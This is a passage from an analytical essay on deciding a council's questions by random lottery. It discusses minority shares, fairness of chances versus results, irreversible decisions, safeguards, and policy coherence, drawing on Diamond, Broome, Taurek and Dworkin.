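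Suppose the council's records show that only 20 of the 50 questions each year divide Red from Blue. A Blue councillor who serves one year then faces the 5 percent risk in the first column. Over two years, the risk falls to 0.6 percent. But if all 50 questions go to the lottery and one of them is the road, Blue has about a 30 percent chance of getting half or less of its expected stake, compared with 0.2 percent when all 50 count equally. A bell-curve estimate using the effective number of 3.8 would give only 21 percent, so step 5 calls for a simulation when stakes are very unequal.

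The council should also consider the risk across all its groups. If it had ten groups of 10 percent, all favoring different answers on each of 50 questions, each group would have an 11 percent chance of falling badly short. On average, about one of the ten would fall badly short in each series of 50. If the council finds that too many, it can decide more questions by lottery, or replace independent draws with a schedule or a running account, which leave less to luck.

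## Whether a fair chance is enough when the results are unequal

If Blue wins only 14 of the council's 50 draws, members who judge the lottery by the chances it gave (ex ante fairness) will be satisfied, but members who judge it by results (ex post fairness) will not. Economists and philosophers have argued over these two standards since the 1960s, mostly using examples in which two people want one prize.

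### Diamond's coin toss

A mother has one sweet, which she can't divide, and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, with equal claims to it. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to one of them.

| | Heads | Tails | Abigail's chance | Benjamin's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abigail | Abigail gets it | Abigail gets it | 100% | 0% |
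| Give it to Benjamin | Benjamin gets it | Benjamin gets it | 0% | 100% |
| Toss a coin | Abigail gets it | Benjamin gets it | 50% | 50% |

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) used a case like this against a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that individuals and society all rank lotteries according to expected utility theory, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. He proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the sweet is worth 1 to either child and both count equally, all three rows of the table total 1, so by this rule the mother has no reason to toss the coin.

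Diamond's example violates the axiom of *independence*, which Harsanyi applied to society's preferences as well as to individuals'. Under this axiom, replacing one prize in a lottery with an equally good prize leaves the lottery as good as it was. If Abigail gets the sweet whether a coin lands heads or tails, the toss is the same as handing it to her. Giving the sweet to Benjamin on tails instead makes the toss fair. The mother thinks it equally good for either child to get the sweet, so by independence the fair toss is no better than handing it to Abigail. But she prefers the fair toss.

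Giving up independence would not be enough to accommodate her preference. Bradley and Stefánsson show in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that it also violates State Dominance, a weaker condition under which two options are equally good if their results are equally good whichever way the coin lands.

Harsanyi replied that tossing a coin does not reduce the inequality, since one child still gets the sweet and the other gets nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that people can reasonably value a chance for its own sake, and that a half-chance of the sweet may be worth more than half as much as the sweet. For example, if the sweet is worth 1 and the value of a chance is its square root, a half-chance is worth about 0.71 to each child. The toss then produces a total value of 1.41, compared with 1 if the sweet simply goes to one child.

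This defence supports giving Blue some chance, but it does not settle how large the chance should be. If the value of a chance rises with its square root, the total is highest when Red has a 69 percent chance on each question and Blue has 31 percent. The best split would be exactly 60 and 40 if the value rose with the logarithm of the chance, as in the Nash product rule. Someone who wants chances in proportion to size therefore needs a further argument, such as the case for giving every ballot equal weight.

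### Why the mother shouldn't toss again

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, raised a puzzle about the mother and her children. The coin lands heads, and Abigail reaches for the sweet. Benjamin objects that his mother preferred tossing a coin to giving Abigail the sweet, and that she now faces the same choice. If she was right to toss before, it seems she should toss again now, and keep tossing without ever handing over the sweet.

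The mother can answer that Benjamin has already had his chance. His argument assumes that only what can still happen matters, which decision theorists call *consequentialism*. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences (1990)* quotes Machina's reply that this assumption is a version of the principle that people like the mother reject, applied over time. If she cares about how she treats her children, the first toss still matters after the coin has landed, because it is part of that treatment.

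Bradley and Stefánsson add that if the mother tosses again only when Abigail wins, Abigail has to win twice to get the sweet. Her overall chance is then one quarter and Benjamin's is three quarters, so the second toss makes the procedure unfair. They also mention another explanation, that the sweet belongs to Abigail once the coin has landed, which they consider compatible with theirs.

The same calculation shows why the council should not allow redraws. If Red could demand one redraw on each question after a Blue ballot came up, Blue would have to win twice, and its chance on each question would fall from 40 percent to 16. If Red could keep demanding redraws until it won, Blue's chance would fall to zero, even though each draw would still be honest. The council should therefore settle the questions, the ballots and the rule for reopening a decision before anyone draws.

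Red may also be tempted to ignore a Blue win, since enacting its own answer would satisfy more people. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a related case where tossing a coin between two people costs a little more than giving the prize to a third person outright. Once the coin has landed, giving the prize to the third person looks more efficient. They argue that a decision maker who values fair chances should still honour the toss, because going back on it would take away the benefit the two people got from having a chance.

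### What a losing ticket is worth

That argument depends on a chance being worth something even to the person who loses. The philosopher John Broome gave a reason to think it is in *Fairness* (1990), where he held that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to how strong the claims are. The mother can't do this with one sweet and two equal claims, but she can give each child an equal chance of getting the sweet, which Broome regarded as partly satisfying each claim. Saunders draws on this idea for politics, suggesting that proportional results would ideally be fairest and that proportional chances may be the best approximation when a group can't achieve those results.

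David Wasserman's *Let Them Eat Chances* (1996) challenges the idea that chances are goods to hand out. Critics of this idea hold that a losing ticket gives its holder nothing. Suppose Benjamin, a child, had a 99 percent chance of winning a sweet and lost. If chances satisfied claims, his claim would be almost fully satisfied, yet he would have no more of the sweet than a child who was never in the draw.

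This objection seems right about what Benjamin has received, but it does not show that the coin toss was pointless. The toss let the mother choose without favouring either child. Benjamin may be disappointed, but he has no grounds to accuse her of favouritism, as he would have if she had simply handed the sweet to his sister.

These two accounts of why a lottery is fair lead to different conclusions about Blue's 14 wins. If having a chance to win partly satisfies a claim, Blue received something on all 50 questions, including the 36 it lost. If a fair draw only rules out favouritism, nobody wronged Blue on those 36 questions, but Blue's claim to a share of the decisions is still partly unmet.

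Broome's argument also gives less support to lotteries in a long series than in a single decision. The mother tosses a coin because she can't divide the sweet, but the council can divide 50 questions between Red and Blue. Someone who sees chances as a substitute for results should prefer to divide the results directly where possible. A fair chance is still the best substitute when one question, such as the road past Blue's houses, matters more than the rest of the series.

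### Counting chances and results together

Economists have also looked for standards that count both fair chances and equal results. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler argued in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (1997) that a good measure should take account of inequality in both expected and final incomes. In *Social Preferences under Risk* (2013), Kota Saito proposed a weighted average of two scores. One is for the fairness of the expected results, and the other is the average of the fairness scores for each possible result.

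In a simple version, two groups of equal size, A and B, disagree about two questions. The score for chances is the lower of the two groups' expected numbers of wins. The score for results is the average, over all possible cases, of the number of wins the less successful group gets in each case. The last column gives both scores equal weight.

| Arrangement | Chances | Results | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
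| Group A decides both questions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One coin toss settles who decides both | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A separate toss for each question | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| One toss settles who goes first, and the other group decides next | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With separate tosses, there is a 50% chance that each group wins one question and a 50% chance that one group wins both. The less successful group therefore wins 0.5 questions on average.

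Someone who counts only chances has no reason to prefer one of the three arrangements that use a coin over another. If only results count, letting one toss decide everything is as bad as letting A decide everything. Anyone who gives some weight to both will rank the four arrangements in the order of the table, so a council can prefer separate draws to a single draw without agreeing on the exact weights. For groups of unequal size, such as Red and Blue, the council would first have to divide each group's wins by its proportional share.

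The two standards also disagree less as the series gets longer. With two questions and separate tosses, the less successful group averages half of its equal share. With 50 questions, it averages about 22.2 wins, or 89 percent of an equal share of 25. The choice of standard matters most when there are few questions or when one outweighs the others.

### Fairness during a series and at the end

People can judge the fairness of a single toss by the chances before it and the result after it. A series of tosses can also be fair or unfair at many points between the first toss and the last.

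Suppose Blue has won six of the first 25 questions, when its proportional share would have been ten. Blue still has a 40 percent chance in each remaining draw, so it can now expect to finish with 16 wins instead of 20. Even members who judge fairness only by chances therefore need to say when they measure those chances. If past draws count, as they do in the mother's answer to Benjamin, Blue has had its full chance on the first 25 questions and will have it on the rest. If only the future matters, the series as a whole now favours Red.

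The running total can also be unfair when the final total is fair. If Blue lost the first 30 questions and won the last 20, it would finish with exactly its proportional share, but a Blue councillor who left after the thirtieth question would have seen Blue lose every time.

Independent draws guarantee that every draw is fair, whatever has happened before, and that before the series begins, each group can expect its proportional share. They do not guarantee a fair running total or a fair final result. Blue, for example, has only about an 11 percent chance of winning exactly its proportional share of 20 questions out of 50.

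No rule can always keep each draw proportional and also correct an unequal total. After six wins in 25 questions, Blue would need a 56 percent chance on each remaining question to bring its expected total back to 20. Red, with 60 of the 100 members, would then have a 44 percent chance on each. A Red councillor who joined halfway through could fairly ask why her ballot counted for less because of luck her party had before she arrived.

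Whether the council owes Blue anything after 14 wins depends on why it adopted the lottery. If the aim was to give every member an equal chance of influence, as in Saunders's defence, the council has met it and owes Blue nothing. If the aim was to stop the same people from losing every time, which was Guinier's concern, results matter too. Fourteen wins would then be a shortfall, though a much smaller one than under majority rule, where Blue would never win.

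The second aim seems to be a lasting minority's main reason to want a lottery, so a fair chance is probably not enough if Blue ends up with two or three wins. But the council should decide on any remedy before the draws begin. If it promises in advance that any group with less than half its expected wins will get better odds later, the promise is part of the procedure and protects Red as well as Blue. Inventing the remedy after seeing who lost would be doing what Benjamin asked his mother to do.

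### How people react to losing a fair draw

Experiments can show whether people accept unequal results from a fair draw, though not which standard is right. In an *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other player, the responder, rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. *Fair Procedures* (Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, 2005) compared two versions of this game. The proposer could make an unequal offer in both, but the alternative was an equal split in one and a fair lottery for the whole sum in the other. Responders treated the unequal offer almost the same way in both versions, as if passing over a fair lottery was as objectionable as passing over an equal split.

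In a second experiment, where a random draw chose the offer, Bolton and colleagues found that responders accepted an unequal result more readily when the draw was unbiased. But later experiments showed that equal chances do not fully replace equal results. Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2012), in *Everyone Wants a Chance*, draw this conclusion from several studies based on *dictator games*, in which the second player can't reject the division. One of these studies is *Give Me a Chance!* (2010) by Michał Krawczyk and Fabrice Le Lec.

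People don't always respond to unfair chances, either. In another experiment by Krawczyk, the members of each group of four had different probabilities of winning prizes, and each proposed a tax to redistribute the winnings. They did not propose higher taxes when the probabilities were more unequal. Grimalda and colleagues suggest that the differences may have been too small or too hard to notice.

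Their own experiment is more relevant to a series of decisions. In it, 426 students at the University of Warwick played 20 rounds, changing partners every round. In each round, both players normally proposed a division of £10, and a computer chose one proposal. The player whose proposal was not chosen then accepted or rejected the other's. In some sessions both proposals had an equal chance of being chosen, and in others one player was at a disadvantage for all 20 rounds. The table shows the estimated probability that a player would accept a low offer.

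| Chance of the disadvantaged player's proposal | Accepting £2 of £10 | Accepting £1.50 of £10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no disadvantage) | 92% | 69% |
| 20% | 85% | 51% |
| 1% | 69% | 28% |
| 0% | 17% | 3% |

The largest drop comes between a 1 percent chance and no chance. This is a problem for judging a lottery by whether the minority accepts it, because Red might be able to get Blue to accept by offering a token chance. But the drop may not be due to the lost chance alone, since players with no chance didn't submit a proposal and so couldn't state what they wanted.

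Grimalda and colleagues also ran sessions in which the computer reassigned the favoured role before every round, and players accepted even extremely unequal chances within a round. Whether the role was fixed or reassigned, every player had the same chance of being favoured before the session began. Fixing the role is like holding one draw for a whole series of decisions, while reassigning it is like holding a draw for each decision, so the result supports separate draws.

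It is still weak evidence about a council. The students were paid for only two of the 20 rounds, chosen at random by the computer, so most of their losses didn't affect their pay. They also faced a new partner each time, whereas Blue faces Red every time. The other experiments tested reactions to a single draw, so they don't show how people feel after losing to the same opponents for the twelfth time. A long series of draws might make people angrier than these experiments suggest, or it might make them more patient because they can hope to win next time.

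People may also change their minds about what is fair once they know part of a lottery's outcome. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues asked people with no money of their own at stake to divide the chances of a payment between two recipients. Before the draw, they most commonly chose the option that made the overall chances fair. After learning part of the outcome, they switched to the option that looked fair from that point on.

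Andreoni and colleagues concluded that the most common attitude was to apply a simple rule of fairness consistently to whatever situation people faced. They also tested whether people were giving in to a temptation they would have resisted if they could have bound themselves in advance, by asking some people to plan for each possible outcome and offering them ways to commit to a choice. Councillors who apply such a rule might vote for the lottery in January and for a redraw in June without seeing any contradiction, or any reason to bind themselves beforehand. It would therefore be unwise to rely on their initial agreement to keep the lottery in place.

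Even people who think a draw would be fair may object to using one. In *Decisions by Coin Toss: Inappropriate but Fair* (2010), Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen found that people resisted tossing a coin even when they agreed that no argument favoured either option. They were especially resistant in decisions about life and death, including when they thought everyone involved should have the same chance. A council's members might therefore willingly draw ballots to set the hall's opening hours but refuse to do so to decide whether to close a hospital ward, even if they consider both sides' claims equally strong.

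## Which decisions to keep out of the lottery

A lottery gives a group roughly its share of decisions when the group takes part in many draws of similar importance and losing one draw does not rule out the next. Closing a hospital ward may not meet those conditions, so councillors may have good reasons to draw ballots for the hall's opening hours but not for the closure.

### Decisions with nothing after them

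Suppose 100 households have to decide where to dig a shared well and will never decide anything together again. Sixty want it in the north of the village and 40 in the south. Drawing a ballot at random gives the southern households a 40 percent chance of getting their choice, but they will get either everything they wanted or nothing, with no later draws to bring their share of wins closer to 40 percent. The draw would also satisfy fewer households on average than a majority vote. And the southern households haven't lost to the others before, so there is no past exclusion for a lottery to correct.

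A one-time decision can still belong to a series. The council can sell its hall only once, but if the sale matters about as much to both groups as their other decisions, the losing side can make up for it in those. The council should ask whether the same people will later make other decisions of similar importance. A vote to dissolve the council always fails this test because dissolution would end the series.

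### Decisions that outweigh the rest

If the road past Blue's houses matters as much to Blue as 50 ordinary questions, a series of 50 questions that includes the road leaves as much to luck as about four equal decisions. To find such questions, the council can ask each group how many ordinary questions it would have to win to make up for losing a particular one. If Blue's answer for the road is 50, the lottery cannot compensate it, because Blue can expect to win only about 20 of the other 49 questions.

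But the council still has to settle the questions it takes out of the lottery. Suppose ten of the 50 questions each matter five times as much to Blue as any of the other 40. If the council draws a ballot for every question, Blue can expect to win 40 percent of its total stake. If the council decides those ten by majority vote and the rest by lottery, Blue loses all ten and its expected share falls to 18 percent (16 of 90). Red could cause this by declaring that whatever Blue cares about most is too important for a lottery. So Red should not be able to exclude a question on its own, and an excluded question should not automatically go to a majority vote.

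### Options that nobody can undo

Suppose a council of 100 draws lots every month to set opening hours. A group of five councillors would get its preferred hours about 5 percent of the time. But if the five wanted to fell an old wood and build on the land, and the council drew lots on that every month, they would need to win only once to get their way permanently, because the wood could not be restored for the months when they lost.

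Let *q* be the chance that the irreversible option wins one draw. It loses that draw with probability 1 − *q*. If the draws are independent, it loses all *n* of them with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance that it has won at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at 5 percent, the chance that the wood is gone passes 50 percent after 14 draws and 90 percent after 45. At one draw a month, the wood will probably be gone within 14 months and almost certainly within a few years, although 95 percent of the council wants to keep it.

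| Support for the irreversible option | Draws for a 50% chance that it has happened | Draws for a 90% chance | Chance within 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 39% |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 92% |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 99.5% |
| 40% | 2 | 5 | over 99.9% |

The wood survives only if the 95 councillors win every draw, because the other five need to win just once. If the question came up only once, the risk to the wood would be 5 percent. If it keeps coming up, the wood will eventually be lost, and a larger majority would only delay this. Repetition makes a lottery fairer for opening hours, but it makes one dangerous here.

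Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If a landowner offers the town a meadow and will otherwise sell it to a builder next month, refusing is the irreversible choice.

### Representatives and policies

In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, Amar argues for drawing ballots at random to choose legislators, but not to decide bills. If bills were decided this way, the losers could resubmit a bill the next day, and the results might contradict each other. He says a ban on resubmission would not solve this, because circumstances sometimes change suddenly and officials would have to decide how much an old proposal must change to count as new. Elections avoid the problem because they are held at fixed intervals. Amar's legislature would still vote by majority. He compares it to a jury, whose members are chosen by lot but usually have to reach a unanimous verdict.

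Resubmission is most dangerous when a bill is irreversible. Either Red or Blue can reopen a dispute about opening hours after a loss, but if they disagree about felling a wood, only the side that wants to fell it can benefit from trying again. The council could allow each question only once a year, much as elections are held at fixed intervals. This would meet much of Amar's objection for opening hours, but it would only delay the likely loss of the wood. A group with 5 percent support would have a better than even chance of having won at least once after 14 years, instead of after 14 months with monthly draws.

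Amar also rules out the lottery for governors, since an eccentric could do far more harm in that office than in one of 50 assembly seats. This suggests that the risk of lasting damage is a better test for excluding a decision than whether it concerns a representative or a policy. A governor has enough power to do such damage, but the council can safely draw for opening hours every year, even though they are a policy.

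### What an extreme ballot can do

A faction with 1 percent support would never win under majority rule. Over 50 lottery draws, it would win 0.5 decisions on average and have a 39 percent chance of winning at least one. If five such factions each want something different, the chance that at least one of them wins is 92 percent.

Saunders doubts that extreme options would keep all their support under a lottery. People can safely cast a protest vote when they know it won't win. He cites a Palestinian voter who said he had backed Hamas only to shock the Fatah party and would not have done so if he had expected Hamas to win. Because an extreme option could win a lottery, some protest voters may abandon it, but its sincere supporters won't be deterred.

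He also considers Clare Chambers's objection that lotteries encourage extremism, because a group with a chance of getting everything it wants has no reason to compromise. One of his answers is public voting, so that people have to make unreasonable demands openly. Open ballots would also make it easier for groups to compromise, because each could check that the other had kept its promise, but they make bribery and intimidation easier too. A council that wants to keep ballots secret could use a rule such as MaxParC, which rewards support for a compromise.

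### The case for drawing lots over lives

Some philosophers defend lotteries for one-off, irreversible decisions with the highest stakes. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), Taurek argues for tossing a coin to decide whether to save one person, David, or five others, because none of the five would lose more than David would. He saw no neutral standpoint from which the five deaths together would be worse than David's. Ben Bradley, in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, traces the coin toss to the principle that everyone should get the greatest equal chance of survival. John Sanders points out that, on Taurek's view, a rescuer should also toss a coin between saving one person and saving ten billion.

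The philosopher Frances Kamm's procedure of proportional chances gives more weight to the number of people in each group. Each of the six people starts with a 1/6 chance, and those whom the rescuer can save together pool theirs, so David's chance is 1/6 and the five have 5/6. In Jens Timmermann's individualist lottery, the rescuer draws one person's name and saves that person and anyone else who can be saved at the same time. The odds are the same as Kamm's when nobody belongs to more than one group. The method resembles drawing a ballot, which also satisfies everyone who agrees with the voter drawn.

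In *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* (2007), Iwao Hirose argues against weighted lotteries because a rescuer should distribute the good of being saved rather than the chance of it. If two hungry people have two loaves between them, tossing one coin for both loaves gives them equal chances, but giving each person a loaf is fairer. Saunders agrees that the loaves should be divided, but answers that people turn to chances when they can't divide the good itself.

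Hirose also objects to pooling chances. Suppose a rescuer can save either A alone or B and C together. If the rescuer draws the name of someone to leave behind, and drawing B means leaving C as well, then A has a 2/3 chance of survival, the reverse of Kamm's odds. But if people can't pool their chances, Hirose argues, avoiding waste leads back to Taurek's even odds. Saunders replies that the first argument assumes pooling and the second rejects it. He proposes drawing the names of those to leave behind one at a time:

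1. If A's name comes up first, which has a 1/3 chance, the rescuer can save both B and C.
2. If B's or C's name comes up first, a second draw decides between A and the other one.
3. If A loses the second draw, the rescuer saves B and C together, since saving both costs A nothing.

A then has a 1/3 chance, and B and C have 2/3, as Kamm proposed.

None of these arguments requires a second rescue, and repetition can count against the lottery. Saunders imagines a shipwreck in which chance puts four of five people in a lifeboat and leaves the fifth alone in the water. If rescuers always save the larger group, everyone aboard has an 80 percent chance of survival before the wreck. Under a weighted lottery, everyone would have only a 68 percent chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so all five would prefer that rescuers always save the larger group. But if David is a fisherman who always sails alone, that policy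 gives him no chance. Saunders grants that across all the fires, shipwrecks and medical shortages in a society, people may have no reason to expect to be in the smaller group more often than others. The case for the lottery then has to rest on the claim that David is owed a chance in this particular rescue.

That claim could justify drawing lots for the well, even though the argument from shares can't. If David is owed a chance, perhaps the southern households are too. But rescue examples assume that everyone has the same thing at stake. That may not be true of the people who want to build on the wood and those who would lose it, including future residents who had no vote. Saunders is also more cautious about lotteries in politics than in rescues. He thinks lottery voting is more likely to be justified when trust is high and stakes are fairly low, as when friends choose a restaurant.

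*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes a middle position, in which the moral value of tossing a coin can outweigh that of saving more people if the groups are nearly equal, such as 1,000,000 and 1,000,001. Similarly, if the households split 51 to 49 over the well, drawing a ballot lowers the average chance of satisfaction by only one percentage point, compared with eight if they split 60 to 40. A one-off decision is therefore a better candidate for a lottery when opinion is almost evenly divided.

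Gerard Vong raised a difficulty about people who belong to several groups. Suppose a rescuer can save either 500 of 1,000 people or any two of them. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024) explain in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries* that a repeated version of Timmermann's lottery would save only two people about half the time, which Vong finds deeply implausible. He defends his own weighted lottery, which divides each person's claim among the groups they belong to and saves 500 people about 67 percent of the time. But Tank and colleagues show that it saves 500 people only 25 percent of the time if the small groups have three members instead of two.

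They also show that the problem arises without overlapping groups. If 500 people are in one group and 1,000 others are in separate pairs, any lottery that gives everyone's claim equal weight has a two-in-three chance of saving only two people. Similarly, if two-thirds of a council's ballots were scattered among tiny factions, a tiny faction would win two draws out of three, even though each one individually had almost no chance of winning.

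### Safeguards and their costs

A lottery can keep tiny factions from winning by requiring a minimum level of support. Saunders suggests 10 percent, similar to the thresholds that many countries set for parties under proportional representation. The threshold would deny every smaller group its share, and he accepts that it may make the rule less equal. If one group has 40 percent of the ballots and twelve others have 5 percent each, only the largest group clears the threshold, so it wins every draw.

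With three or more options, a threshold also gives voters a reason to misstate their first choice. If a plan with 8 percent support falls below the threshold, ballots for it have no effect, so its supporters are better off naming their second choice. A threshold also does little to keep irreversible options from being chosen, since a group with 10 percent support still has a better than even chance of winning at least once in seven draws.

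The threshold of about 1 percent in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* addresses Amar's narrower worry that citizens would vote for themselves in the hope of winning the benefits of office. A council that lets members write in their own proposals might need a similar rule, because otherwise each member could propose a grant to herself.

Protected rights are a better defence against unjust options because they don't depend on a group's size. Saunders notes that courts can strike down a policy that violates rights whether it won by lottery or by majority. The council should have options checked for such violations before the draw, so that nobody wins a decision and then loses it. A plan can be ruinous without violating anyone's rights, so the council also needs a limit on how much money a single draw can commit.

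The council could require a two-thirds majority for irreversible steps, so that neither Red nor Blue could fell the wood alone. But this rule favours whichever side likes things as they are, and it protects only fairly large minorities. Five councillors who wanted to keep the wood could not stop 95 who wanted to fell it.

Another option is to delay irreversible proposals by requiring them to win two draws a year apart. A 5 percent group's chance on each attempt would fall to 0.25 percent, and it would need 277 attempts instead of 14 to pass a 50 percent chance of success. The rule would reduce the smaller group's chance by a larger proportion. Red's chance would fall from 60 percent to 36 percent, and Blue's from 40 percent to 16 percent. The council would have to apply the rule to both groups.

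A second draw also gives a ballot to people who join during the delay. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* discusses an example of Vong's in which two sailors fall overboard and a lottery decides who gets the only buoy. Before anyone throws it, two more sailors fall in. The question is whether fairness requires another lottery. A council that has already decided to wait a year has time for a second one, though a rescuer on a stormy sea may not.

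### A checklist for sorting decisions

The council should sort its questions before anyone votes, using written criteria that neither group can change alone. It should also record how much each excluded question matters to each group, so that auditors can check whether the exclusions have taken away most of Blue's share.

1. **Does an option violate a protected right or exceed the spending limit?** Remove that option before the draw.
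2. **Is the dispute about a fact, such as whether a bridge will hold?** Get expert advice or take a majority vote.
3. **Can the group divide the thing in dispute?** Divide it in proportion to support.
4. **Do the same people keep losing on questions like this one?** If not, use majority rule.
5. **Could a later decision undo every option at a reasonable cost?** If not, require a two-thirds majority or two draws a year apart, and limit how often the question can come up. Check first whether doing nothing is also irreversible.
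6. **Will the same people make enough other decisions of similar importance to make up for a loss?** If not, try to negotiate a settlement that both groups accept. Draw lots only if the two sides have comparable amounts at stake and agree that a fair chance is enough.
7. **Does the question pass all these tests?** Put it in the lottery.

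## Keeping policy coherent when rival plans take turns

Some decisions look suitable for a lottery but turn out badly when the council draws lots on them repeatedly. Suppose Red wants a tramway and Blue wants a ring road, and either would serve the town well. If the council draws a Red ballot this year and a Blue one the next, the town pays for rails and then for tarmac, but completes neither the tramway nor the road.

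Repeated draws can also produce decisions that contradict each other in principle. If the council draws a new ballot for every application to turn a garage into a flat, one household may get permission while a neighbour with an identical garage is refused. Nothing is left half-built, but the neighbour can fairly ask why the two households were treated differently.

### Plans that need time to work

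Suppose the council draws a random ballot every period to choose between Red's plan, with 60 percent support, and Blue's, with 40 percent. A plan pays off only from its third consecutive period, so the same side must win three draws in a row. The chance of this is 0.6³ (21.6 percent) for Red and 0.4³ (6.4 percent) for Blue, so a plan pays off in only 28 percent of periods.

Blue wins 40 percent of the periods but gets only 23 percent of the payoffs (6.4 out of 28), because a smaller group is much less likely to win three times in a row. An auditor who counted only draws would therefore overestimate Blue's share of the payoffs.

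The council could instead let each draw govern a block of ten periods. The chosen plan would then always produce benefits in the last eight periods of its block. It would also produce them in the first two if the previous draw chose the same plan, which has a 52 percent chance (0.6² + 0.4²). The council would see benefits in at least 80 percent of periods, and in about 90 percent on average.

But 100 periods would then contain ten draws instead of 100, so each group's share would depend more on luck. Its standard deviation would rise from about 5 percentage points to about 15. The table shows the trade-off for other block lengths over 100 periods.

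| Periods per block | Periods that pay off, on average | Blue's share of the payoffs | Standard deviation of Blue's share of periods | Chance that Blue gets 20 periods or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 23% | 5 points | below 0.01% |
| 2 | 52% | 31% | 7 points | 0.2% |
| 5 | 81% | 38% | 11 points | 5% |
| 10 | 90% | 39% | 15 points | 17% |
| 20 | 95% | 39% | 22 points | 34% |
| 50 | 98% | 40% | 35 points | 36% |

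Most of the benefit of lengthening comes from the first few added periods. Moving from one period to five raises the payoffs by 53 points, while moving from ten to 20 raises them by only five. Each move adds about six points to the standard deviation.

The right block length depends on how long a plan takes to start working. If a plan produces nothing for its first *k* periods, and a block lasts *L* periods (at least *k*), the council loses a fraction 0.48*k*/*L* of all periods to start-up, where 0.48 is the chance that two successive draws pick different plans. To keep the loss below 10 percent, a block has to last about five times as long as the start-up time. A tramway that takes four years to build would need blocks of about 20 years, and five draws would take a century. The council would do better to negotiate a transport plan that both groups can accept.

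Members could vote on the length of a block at the same time as they vote on the plans. Since nobody would know yet whose plan the block would protect, each member would have to weigh the risk of being stuck with the other side's plan against the wish to keep her own side's plan in place.

A council with several separate policy areas can use long blocks without making each side's overall share depend more on luck. Suppose it has ten equally important areas, gives each one ten-period blocks, and draws for a different area each period. Every plan then runs for ten periods, but the council still makes 100 draws in 100 periods, so the standard deviation of Blue's overall share falls back to about 5 points. This works only if the areas don't depend on each other. If the housing plan puts new homes along a planned tramway, separate draws for housing and transport may select those homes but a ring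 road instead of the tramway.

### One ballot for linked questions

If the council divides the route across town into northern and southern halves and draws a ballot for each, there is a 48 percent chance that one half gets a tramway and the other a ring road. If it divides the route into five stretches, the chance that all five get the same project is below 9 percent.

The remedy is to have each member write down a plan for the whole route, then draw one ballot to decide all of it. The chosen plan is then one that at least one voter thought made sense, and Red and Blue keep their 60 and 40 percent chances. Voting on the whole route also lets a councillor who wants a tramway on both halves or on neither vote honestly, because she can write down her favourite complete route.

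Majority voting can also give inconsistent answers to linked questions. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) describes three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. One judge finds both, another finds a contract but no breach, and the third finds a breach but no contract. Each judge is consistent, but the court finds by two-to-one majorities that there was a contract, that there was a breach, and that the defendant is not liable.

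Drawing a separate ballot for each of the three questions would produce a contradiction 48 percent of the time, while drawing one judge's ballot for all three would never produce one. A court should not decide lawsuits by drawing ballots, but a council can make similarly contradictory decisions when it votes separately on a project, its cost and the tax to pay for it.

The council needs to bundle questions only when their answers have to work together in practice, like two halves of a route, not whenever they share a rationale. Kornhauser and Sager imagine three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia prefers the bistro's food and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane also thinks the ribs are better, but wants the bistro because it is closer. If the friends voted first on whether food or distance should decide, and then on which food was better, they would go for ribs, although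 two of the three want the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager think they should go to the bistro, since a choice that only adds up people's preferences doesn't need an agreed set of reasons.

Bundling, like using long blocks, makes each group's share of decisions more variable. If the council decides ten of its 50 questions with a single draw, the standard deviation of Blue's share rises from 7 points to about 12. Red can't lower Blue's expected share by bundling more questions, but it can make that share more variable, so neither group should control the bundles alone.

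When the links are looser, the council can take the questions one at a time and announce each result before members vote on the next. A swimming pool and a bus route past its site might each be worth having alone, but some members may want the bus route only if the pool goes ahead. They can decide how to vote on the bus route once they know the result for the pool.

### Dworkin's objection to checkerboard laws

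In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected on principle to "checkerboard" laws, which treat similar cases differently on arbitrary grounds so that each side of a moral dispute gets part of what it wants. In his best-known example, a country divided over abortion makes it a crime for women born in even years but not for women born in odd years.

Westmoreland (1991) explains in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism* that Dworkin begins by granting that such a law is fair, in the sense that each group has a share of control over the law. A lottery is fair to Blue in the same sense. Dworkin also thinks that justice does not rule out such a law. People who believe abortion is wrong should prefer a law that prevents some abortions to one that prevents none, and people who believe a ban is wrong should prefer a partial ban to a complete one. Only a lasting majority, which can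 expect to win outright every time, has a reason of justice to refuse all such deals.

Yet most people on both sides would reject the law. Dworkin infers that they also value what he calls *integrity*, the principle that a state should act on one coherent set of principles. If the state lets one woman choose because the choice is hers, it can't consistently punish another for making the same choice.

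Deciding individual cases by lottery produces checkerboard results, as with the two garages, but using a lottery to choose a general rule can avoid them. Dworkin accepted compromises about which scheme of justice to adopt, and objected only to schemes that are themselves a mixture. Besson (2003) develops this distinction in *Four Arguments Against Compromising Justice Internally*, and the compromises she accepts include some that give each side part of what it claims in turn. The council could therefore draw lots between "anyone may convert a garage" and "nobody may", and apply the winning rule to every applicant.

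Drawing less often reduces unequal treatment as well as false starts. If the council draws a rule every year, a household that applies a year after its neighbour has a 48 percent chance of facing a different rule. With ten-year blocks, the chance is about 5 percent.

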